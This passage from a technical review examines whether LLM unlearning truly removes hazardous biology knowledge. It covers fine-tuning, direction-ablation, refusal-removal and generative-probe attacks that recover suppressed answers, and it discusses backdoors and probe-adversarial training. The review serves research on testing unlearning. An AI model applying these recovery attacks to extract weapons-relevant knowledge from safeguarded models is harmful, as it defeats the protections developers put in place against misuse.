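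The two attacks combined recovered the least knowledge from the IDK-AP model, but its MMLU accuracy was only 47% before the mathematics training and 41% after it. The low recovery may reflect damage to the model as much as missing knowledge.

### Why would mathematics restore biology?

The 92% for RMU is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' experiment, in which fine-tuning on mathematics restored almost nothing in an RMU version of Qwen2.5-14B. It also counts against the idea that fine-tuning removes RMU's junk only if the training text triggers it, unless text about mathematics also triggers some junk in this RMU model. The two experiments used different models, strengths of unlearning and lengths of fine-tuning, any of which could contribute to the different results.

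Experiments on very small networks point to another mechanism. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one logical clause from such networks, fine-tuned them on unrelated clauses, and considered two ways the erased clause might return. Fine-tuning might shift the weights more or less at random, which could be enough to make the clause identifiable again, or it might specifically reverse the erasure. The paper measured what fraction of the change in the weights was parallel to the change that erasure had made. This fraction was close to 1 in every scenario, so the unrelated training had mostly undone the erasure.

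Dang and colleagues' failure with Wikipedia text shows that the subject of the fine-tuning text can matter a great deal. The toy result is therefore at most part of the answer, since it implies that the subject would matter less than expected if language models behave the same way.

### Probes and fixed directions on two more models

Neither repeat trained linear probes to look for leftover biology knowledge. Sharma and Trivedi did so for two versions of Zephyr besides the RMU one, and also changed the activations of the same models. One version was unlearned with ELM and the other with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and doesn't need the original model as a reference.

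On the biology questions, the ELM model chose the correct letter 24% of the time and the SimNPO model 46%. Probes that predict the letter reached 32% on ELM and 53% on SimNPO, compared with 67% on the original Zephyr. Removing a direction computed using only the ELM model raised its accuracy to 39%. Adding the average difference between the original and unlearned activations at one layer raised SimNPO's accuracy to 60%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect in either model.

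So far, the results fit the usual pattern, in which changing a model reveals more knowledge than probing it. However, the probes that judge each option separately reached 51% on ELM, clearly above the fixed direction, and 59% on SimNPO, roughly equal to it. As with RMU, cues in the wording may explain part of these scores, and there was no control model to measure how much.

### Is the knowledge hidden behind refusal?

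Unlearning might work by triggering the refusal behavior that a chat model already has. To test this, the forum study looked in each model for the direction that controls refusal and removed it. It checked on separate harmful requests that this stopped the model from refusing, then asked the biology questions again.

Only ILU-RMU passed that check. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to 0%, but its biology accuracy did not improve (the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points). The matched and random control directions had no effect either. The direction based on hazardous biology had recovered 61% from the same model, so whatever blocks its answers is separate from ordinary refusal.

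The null result applies only to forced-choice scoring, which already bypasses refusals. The original Llama refuses 98% of harmful requests but still scores 73.2% when the scorer compares only the four answer letters. Removing the refusal direction could therefore leave this score unchanged even if the model's written answers omitted knowledge because of refusals.

The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Removing the direction only partly reduced refusals in the RMU model. The IDK-AP model, which was trained to say it doesn't know, had stopped refusing harmful requests altogether as a side effect of that training. The remaining three models produced text too garbled to judge.

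Results differ for models that use refusal as their unlearning target. In Dang and colleagues' model with the added refusal vector, ablating the difference from the original Zephyr recovered 96% of the lost biology accuracy. Another forum project attacked LUNAR, a method that edits one matrix to steer activations toward "I don't know" replies. Removing part of the difference between refused and answered prompts raised correct answers about invented contracts from about 5% to 45%. Whether a refusal direction hides unlearned knowledge depends on how the developers trained the model.

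### What the models wrote

The forum study then examined written answers from RMU and ILU-RMU after ablation. It compared questions that the models answered correctly only after ablation with questions they had answered correctly all along.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Text contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
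| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The last column also includes incoherent answers. The original Llama's rate of contradictions was about 7%, so the high rates in the unlearned models come mostly from the models themselves and have little to do with whether ablation restored an answer. Comparing 40–47% with 60–63% isolates the restored answers.

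The samples were small. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a sample of 30 answers. If that was the size, the gaps of 23 points for RMU and 13 points for ILU-RMU each have a standard error of about 13 points. Pooling the two models gives 43% against 62%, a difference of about two standard errors. This difference is suggestive, but a second reader or another 30 answers could change it. An even smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, but the reader knew which group each answer belonged to.

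Lucky guesses must account for some of the missing reasoning. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. If it knows 38.5% of the answers, its accuracy will be

0.385 + 0.615 ÷ 4 = 0.539

which is what RMU scored after ablation. About 29% of its correct answers would then be guesses, and reasoning could support at most 71% of them. The observed 40% is well below that, so guessing isn't the whole explanation. The recovered share of 57% already allows for guesses, because the unlearned model was getting about a quarter of the questions right by chance before the attack.

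This was a short training project by one person, using one unrelated dataset and one base model. Its accuracy figures come from the full benchmark and are fairly solid. The figures on reasoning are more tentative and need a larger check.

### What a higher score can mean

GradDiff's rise from 26.4% to 54.1% came with a jump in MMLU from 24.9% to 54.7%. The forum study treats this gain as confounded because the mathematics training had repaired the model in general, and it is confounded as a test of whether GradDiff had selectively hidden biology. But school mathematics can't teach a model about pathogens, so much of the biology that came back was probably already in the broken model. Some of the gain may also come from the model regaining its ability to exploit cues in the options.

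Fine-tuning doesn't always repair a collapsed model. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had collapsed after gradient-difference unlearning. They used hazardous papers, and the model's accuracy on general questions rose only from 24.0% to 25.7%. Their attack on RMU raised accuracy on hazardous biology, but also on related biology that the model should have kept, where it rose from 60% to 77.5%. Part of a restored WMDP score may therefore come from ordinary biology knowledge that unlearning had accidentally damaged and that helps with the harder questions.

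The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, yet ablation raised its forced-choice accuracy by 30 points. The forum study doubts that this is genuine recovery, and it attributes NPO-ILU's smaller gain from fine-tuning to nothing more than a change in which letter ranks highest. But a 30-point gain on 1,273 questions is too large to be chance. The direction that the study removed held no answers to individual questions, and MMLU stayed flat, so the model must have had information about the biology answers that it could not express in the text it generated.

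Deeb and Roger's definition of removal requires that the weights not depend on the answer, so choosing the correct letter on a multiple-choice question is enough to show that unlearning failed. It is much weaker evidence of danger. A model that picks the correct option and then argues for a different one, or writes nothing readable, gives little help to someone trying to build a weapon, although further training might repair its writing too.

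## 2026: trained decoders read knowledge that linear probes missed

A model that regains its multiple-choice score may still be unable to write the answers. Linear probes on unlearned models have a similar limit, because they only predict a letter. In September 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained probes that write whole answers from a model's activations. These probes recovered more hazardous biology knowledge from models unlearned with RMU than from models unlearned with two other methods, although linear probes do little better than chance on RMU models. The researchers conclude that current unlearning methods suppress knowledge in a model's outputs but leave it in the activations.

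### How a generative probe works

A model's output layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. To make a *generative probe*, the tester attaches a copy of the unlearned model's output layer to an earlier layer and trains only the copy. Before training, the probe is essentially the logit lens. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer.

The training data are 80% of the forget questions, with their correct answers. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of an answer, the probe at layer ℓ minimizes

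−Σ log P(aₜ | activation at layer ℓ after the question and the first t − 1 answer tokens)

averaged over the training questions. Training makes up to 50 passes over the data and stops early if three passes bring no improvement. The probe then writes its own answers to the remaining 20% of the questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' probe is linear, although they contrast their method with linear probing. It computes Wh + b, as a four-letter probe does. The main differences are its size and what it is trained on. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a generative probe for it has about 131 million weights, compared with about 16,000 for a four-letter probe. The generative probe is also trained on every token of every answer instead of one letter per question.

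One of their examples uses a news story about Elton John. The question is which year a friend hosted his stag party, and the correct answer is 2005. A model unlearned with NPO wrote 2004, but the probe three layers before the end wrote 2005. With SimNPO, the model wrote 2000 and the probe again wrote 2005.

### A theorem about activations and outputs

The same paper offers a theorem on how an answer can be present in the activations and missing from the output. Let S be the sensitive content of the answer, R the activation at the last layer, and Z the token that the model outputs. Suppose that R shifts along some direction v depending on S. Let μ_S be the average position along v for content S, and τ² the variance of the noise around it. The first bound is

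I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

where I is mutual information and N(μ_S), the *entropy power*, measures how widely μ_S is spread. If N(μ_S) is three times τ² and the logarithm has base 2, the activations hold at least one bit about S. The output layer doesn't appear in this formula at all.

The second bound covers the output:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

C is the prompt plus the answer so far, and ε measures how unevenly the output layer responds to a shift along v. If the shift adds the same amount to every token's score, ε is zero, because only differences between scores affect the probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three tokens probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. A developer could therefore make ε zero by changing only the output layer. The output would then carry no information about S, but the activations would still carry as much as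 before.

The proof is less convincing than this picture. It assumes noise that is independent of the prompt, but the paper describes a language model as one where the prompt fully determines the activation. If so, the quantity in the second bound is zero for every model, even one that answers every question correctly, because an output computed from the prompt gives no information about S beyond what the prompt provides. The first bound also falls to zero if S can take only a fixed number of values, such as four answer options.

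In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) give a simpler argument for the same conclusion, that no score based on outputs alone can prove that knowledge is gone. They start with any model that passes a test of its outputs and build a second model with identical outputs. The second model's hidden layer also contains all the features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. The second model therefore passes the same test, but a probe on that layer can read everything it could have read before unlearning.

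The argument shows that a model could hide knowledge in this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether models unlearned with NPO or RMU do. It also doesn't cover knowledge that stays in the weights and never reaches the activations, as seems to happen in the RMU version of Zephyr.

### Results on three benchmarks

TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on them, then made it unlearn the 400 questions about 20 of those authors. They scored written answers by *entailment*, the share of answers that a separate language model classified as implying the correct answer. For almost all unlearning methods, the probes at intermediate layers scored higher than the model's written answers.

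MUSE-News uses BBC articles published after August 2023. In one task, the model continues an article from its opening, and its continuation is compared with the real one. In the other, it answers short questions about the news. The researchers used 100 items for each task and Llama-2-7B as the base model. Probes at several layers recovered a considerable amount of article text. On the short questions, probes at the final layers did better than the models' own answers.

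The unlearned models were all versions of Zephyr. The WMDP biology questions were given without their answer options, and a language model graded the written answers from 1 to 4. On the original multiple-choice questions, RMU had the lowest accuracy at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. The generative probes reversed this order, recovering substantially more knowledge from RMU than from SimNPO or NPO.

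That agrees with the earlier attacks on Zephyr by Łucki and colleagues, in which fine-tuning, direction ablation and pruning all recovered a larger share from RMU than from NPO. It is still surprising for a test that only reads activations, because a probe should find little if RMU's junk stops the later layers from computing an answer.

The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Four-letter probes may have missed some knowledge, since Sharma and Trivedi's probes that judge each option separately also found more in the RMU model than their letter probes did. Alternatively, the generative probe may have supplied part of the answer itself. RMU leaves most of a model's general abilities intact, and a probe trained on hundreds of biology answers could learn to write plausible biology, which a grader using a four-point scale may give partial credit.

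### What the probe may have learned

A generative probe is partly a fine-tuning attack, because it trains many weights on forget data. But it doesn't change the layers below it, so it can't repair a computation that unlearning has disrupted. A high score on held-out questions therefore means either that the activations contain the answers or that the probe learned something from the training questions that helps it answer the held-out ones.

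The second possibility is a real concern on TOFU. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so unless the researchers split the questions by author, the probe trained on other questions about the authors in the test set. Feng and colleagues found that this kind of training raised accuracy on held-out TOFU questions even in a model that had never seen the authors.

The obvious check is to train the same probe on a model that was never trained on the forget set, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such baseline. Their "original" model had been trained on the forget set, so it gives an upper reference point for the probe's score but not a lower one.

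Other work suggests that the floor on TOFU is well above zero. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without the forget set still answered many of the forget questions correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to infer. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that such a model, given the preceding tokens of a correct answer, predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time.

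Kim and colleagues also found a way to read activations without training a decoder on the answers. They gave questions about the forget set to the model that had never seen it, and replaced its last-token activation at one layer with the one from a model that knew the answers. The first model's remaining layers then produced the answer. Accuracy rose from 61% to 100%. Those layers had never learned the facts, so the improvement must have come from the substituted activation.

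A transplant from the last layer is almost guaranteed to work because hardly any computation remains. The transplant often worked from an earlier layer too, which is more informative, and that layer varied widely between tokens. The experiment used activations from a model before unlearning. Activations from an unlearned model would show which answers it still computes, with no risk that the decoder had learned those answers.

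Kim and colleagues also found that the plain logit lens located the layer at which an answer becomes readable more accurately than the tuned lens or a second trained lens, which is another reason to be careful with trained decoders. They suspect that training lets a lens predict a token before the model has computed it. They trained those lenses on general text, and a probe trained on forget answers has more opportunity to predict a token too early.

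An experiment on image classifiers by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation. They planted *backdoors*, patterns that make a classifier give the attacker's chosen label, and then edited the last layer until the backdoors seemed to be gone. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three types of pattern.

| Test | Patch | Blended image | Warp |
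|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the activations before the edit | 94 | 100 | 73 |
| The same reading in a clean network | 1.5 | 58 | 2.4 |
| One training step on the edited network | 97 | 100 | 76 |

For the blended image, the activation reading reached 58% in a network that never had a backdoor, so a reading of 100% does not prove that one is hidden. Brief fine-tuning on 120 clean images and 8 with the pattern raised the success rate in the clean network to only 1–2%. For this pattern, fine-tuning therefore distinguished a hidden backdoor from an absent one much better than reading the activations did. The study did not test language models, so the result may not carry over to them.

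The MUSE-News continuations are less exposed to this problem than the TOFU questions, because training on some articles can't teach a probe the wording of another. But they are scored with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Two unrelated news stories will share words like "the" and "said", so any fluent continuation scores above zero. The NPO model scored 0.3 out of 100, which suggests that it wrote hardly any normal text, so a probe could score higher just by producing fluent news prose.

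The test sets are also small. With 80 held-out questions on TOFU, an entailment score near 27% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With 20 questions on MUSE-News, the standard error can be as large as 11 points. Small differences between layers or methods could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Training a model against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues then used their probes to design an unlearning method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It minimizes

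L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

where L_forget is NPO's loss, L_retain preserves other abilities, and L_probe is the average loss of probes trained to predict the forget text from four chosen layers. The minus sign rewards the model for making even well-trained probes fail. This takes two to three times as long as NPO alone.

To test whether PARS resists relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned models on part of the forget set for 75 steps. One of the baselines was SAM, a version of NPO designed to withstand this kind of attack. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on MUSE-News before and after the attack.

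| Method | Article text | Short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS had the lowest scores after the attack. Compared with SAM, it reduced recall of article text by 35% and scores on the short questions by 10%. The paper's text gives reductions of 61% and 19%, which don't follow from these figures.

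After the attack, GradDiff and SimNPO scored well above the original model on article text, so the attack must have taught them some of it. It probably taught the PARS model some too. The PARS model's lower score could mean that less of the text was left in its weights, or only that it learned more slowly. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to give the same 75 training steps to a model that had never seen the articles.

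On TOFU, PARS had the lowest entailment score before the attack, 13.0 compared with NPO's 18.6, but both scored 20.4 afterward. The original model scored 26.7. Training against the probes made the facts harder to get from the model's ordinary answers but no harder to recover with the attack.

PARS may also have pushed the model too far. One measure is how improbable the least likely tokens in the forget text are under the model, in standard deviations. The original model scored −1.8 and the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, but PARS scored −104.6. A model that had never been trained on the text would hardly score that low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a method can erase more than retraining would, and that this is also detectable.

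On MUSE-News, the models' ordinary outputs revealed a lot without any probe. With every unlearning method, the model kept more than 60% of the original's score on the short questions. When the researchers took the best of 64 sampled answers to each question, the scores rose to between 80.6 and 93.2, compared with 96.4 for the original. "Hidden" is therefore a strong word for facts that a model gives when asked repeatedly, although lucky guesses must account for some of these scores, particularly where the answer is a year.

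### A probe that detects memorized text

Probing and fine-tuning appear at first to agree in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, May 2026). The researchers trained a tiny four-layer model to recite a secret sentence, then applied five published unlearning methods. Four stopped the recitation, but a linear probe still detected the secret perfectly after all five. After they applied an edit of their own, one training step brought the secret back.

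Neither the fine-tuning result nor the probe result is strong. The training step used the secret itself, and the unedited model took two steps by the same count, so the speed isn't evidence of what the edit left behind. The probe had only one secret to recognize, so Rupa and Andy call its perfect score "saturated by construction". When they instead fine-tuned the edited model on background text that didn't contain the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

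A second experiment was better controlled. It used nine secrets and tested the probe on one that was left out of the probe's training. The researchers also trained a clean model that never memorized any secrets, then trained the memorizing model to imitate it. After this training, the memorizing model gave the secrets a probability of about 0.003%, but the probe still scored 92% on it, compared with at most 66% on the clean model. Here the probe did find a difference that the outputs no longer showed.

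The probe detects whether a text belongs to the memorized group, not what the text says. Rupa and Andy showed this on Pythia-70M, a small public model that can recite software licenses. They removed the probe's direction from the activations at one layer. The probe's lead over a control comparison at that layer fell from 64 percentage points to 16, but the model still recited the licenses almost as well as before. The probe had evidently detected a sign of memorization that the model doesn't need for recitation. This sign is also partly an artifact, since a Pythia model with random weights produced an average lead of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model.

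A probe trained on texts that Pythia had memorized in pretraining also failed to detect a secret added by fine-tuning. Reisizadeh and colleagues used fine-tuning to add the TOFU and MUSE-News facts, so their results on those benchmarks may not hold for pretrained knowledge.

Rupa and Andy also trained Pythia to defeat their probe, much as PARS does with generative probes. The new probe's accuracy at the last layer fell to 0%, meaning that it put every held-out text in the wrong group. This does not show erasure, because swapping the two labels would make the probe perfect. The defense also covered only activations at the last token, and a probe that averaged over all tokens still reached 91% to 96% accuracy at the middle layers. Rupa and Andy could lower that figure by training against the second probe too.

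### Whether an internal score predicts recovery

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a measurement of the activations to predict which models' unlearning an attacker will be able to reverse. Such a prediction would save a lot of work. The measurement starts from the same kind of vector that Seyitoğlu and colleagues used, the activation on a question minus the activation on the same question with the names replaced.

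They reason that if a model knows a subject, these differences should point in similar directions for different questions about it. They average the differences within ten groups of questions, scale each average to length one, and calculate the mean squared distance between the resulting vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. In all ten chat models they tested, the directions were more scattered for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter.

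They then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, and compared several internal scores with the success of later attacks. One attack put five solved examples in the prompt, another searched for a text string that would draw out the answer, and a third added a steering vector to the activations. The table gives rank correlations over 44 or 45 unlearned models. The two entropy scores are higher when the vectors spread over more directions.

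| Internal score | Examples in the prompt | Optimized prompts | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of group directions | −0.51 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the differences | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.48 |
| Entropy of the raw activations | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.27 |

No score predicted recovery under all three attacks. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery from examples in the prompt, while greater entropy was associated with more recovery from the other two attacks. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a dispersed representation gives those two attacks more directions to exploit, but they didn't test this. None of the scores reliably predicted the success of a fourth attack, which tries to infer whether a text was in the training data.

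The scatter score's strongest correlation is also with the results of an attack that barely worked, adding examples to the prompt. No unlearned model gained more than two correct answers out of 25, and some lost up to three, so the correlation is based on differences of a question or two between models.

Peleg and colleagues ran no fine-tuning attacks, which would have been useful where their score and the other attacks disagree. For example, after gradient ascent on Harry Potter, Llama-3-8B's scatter was 0.53, slightly below the original model's 0.59. By their reasoning, the model still knew the books. But its answers had no overlap with the correct ones, and none of the three attacks in the table recovered anything. The attacks may have been too weak for such a damaged model, or the score may measure something other than recoverable knowledge.
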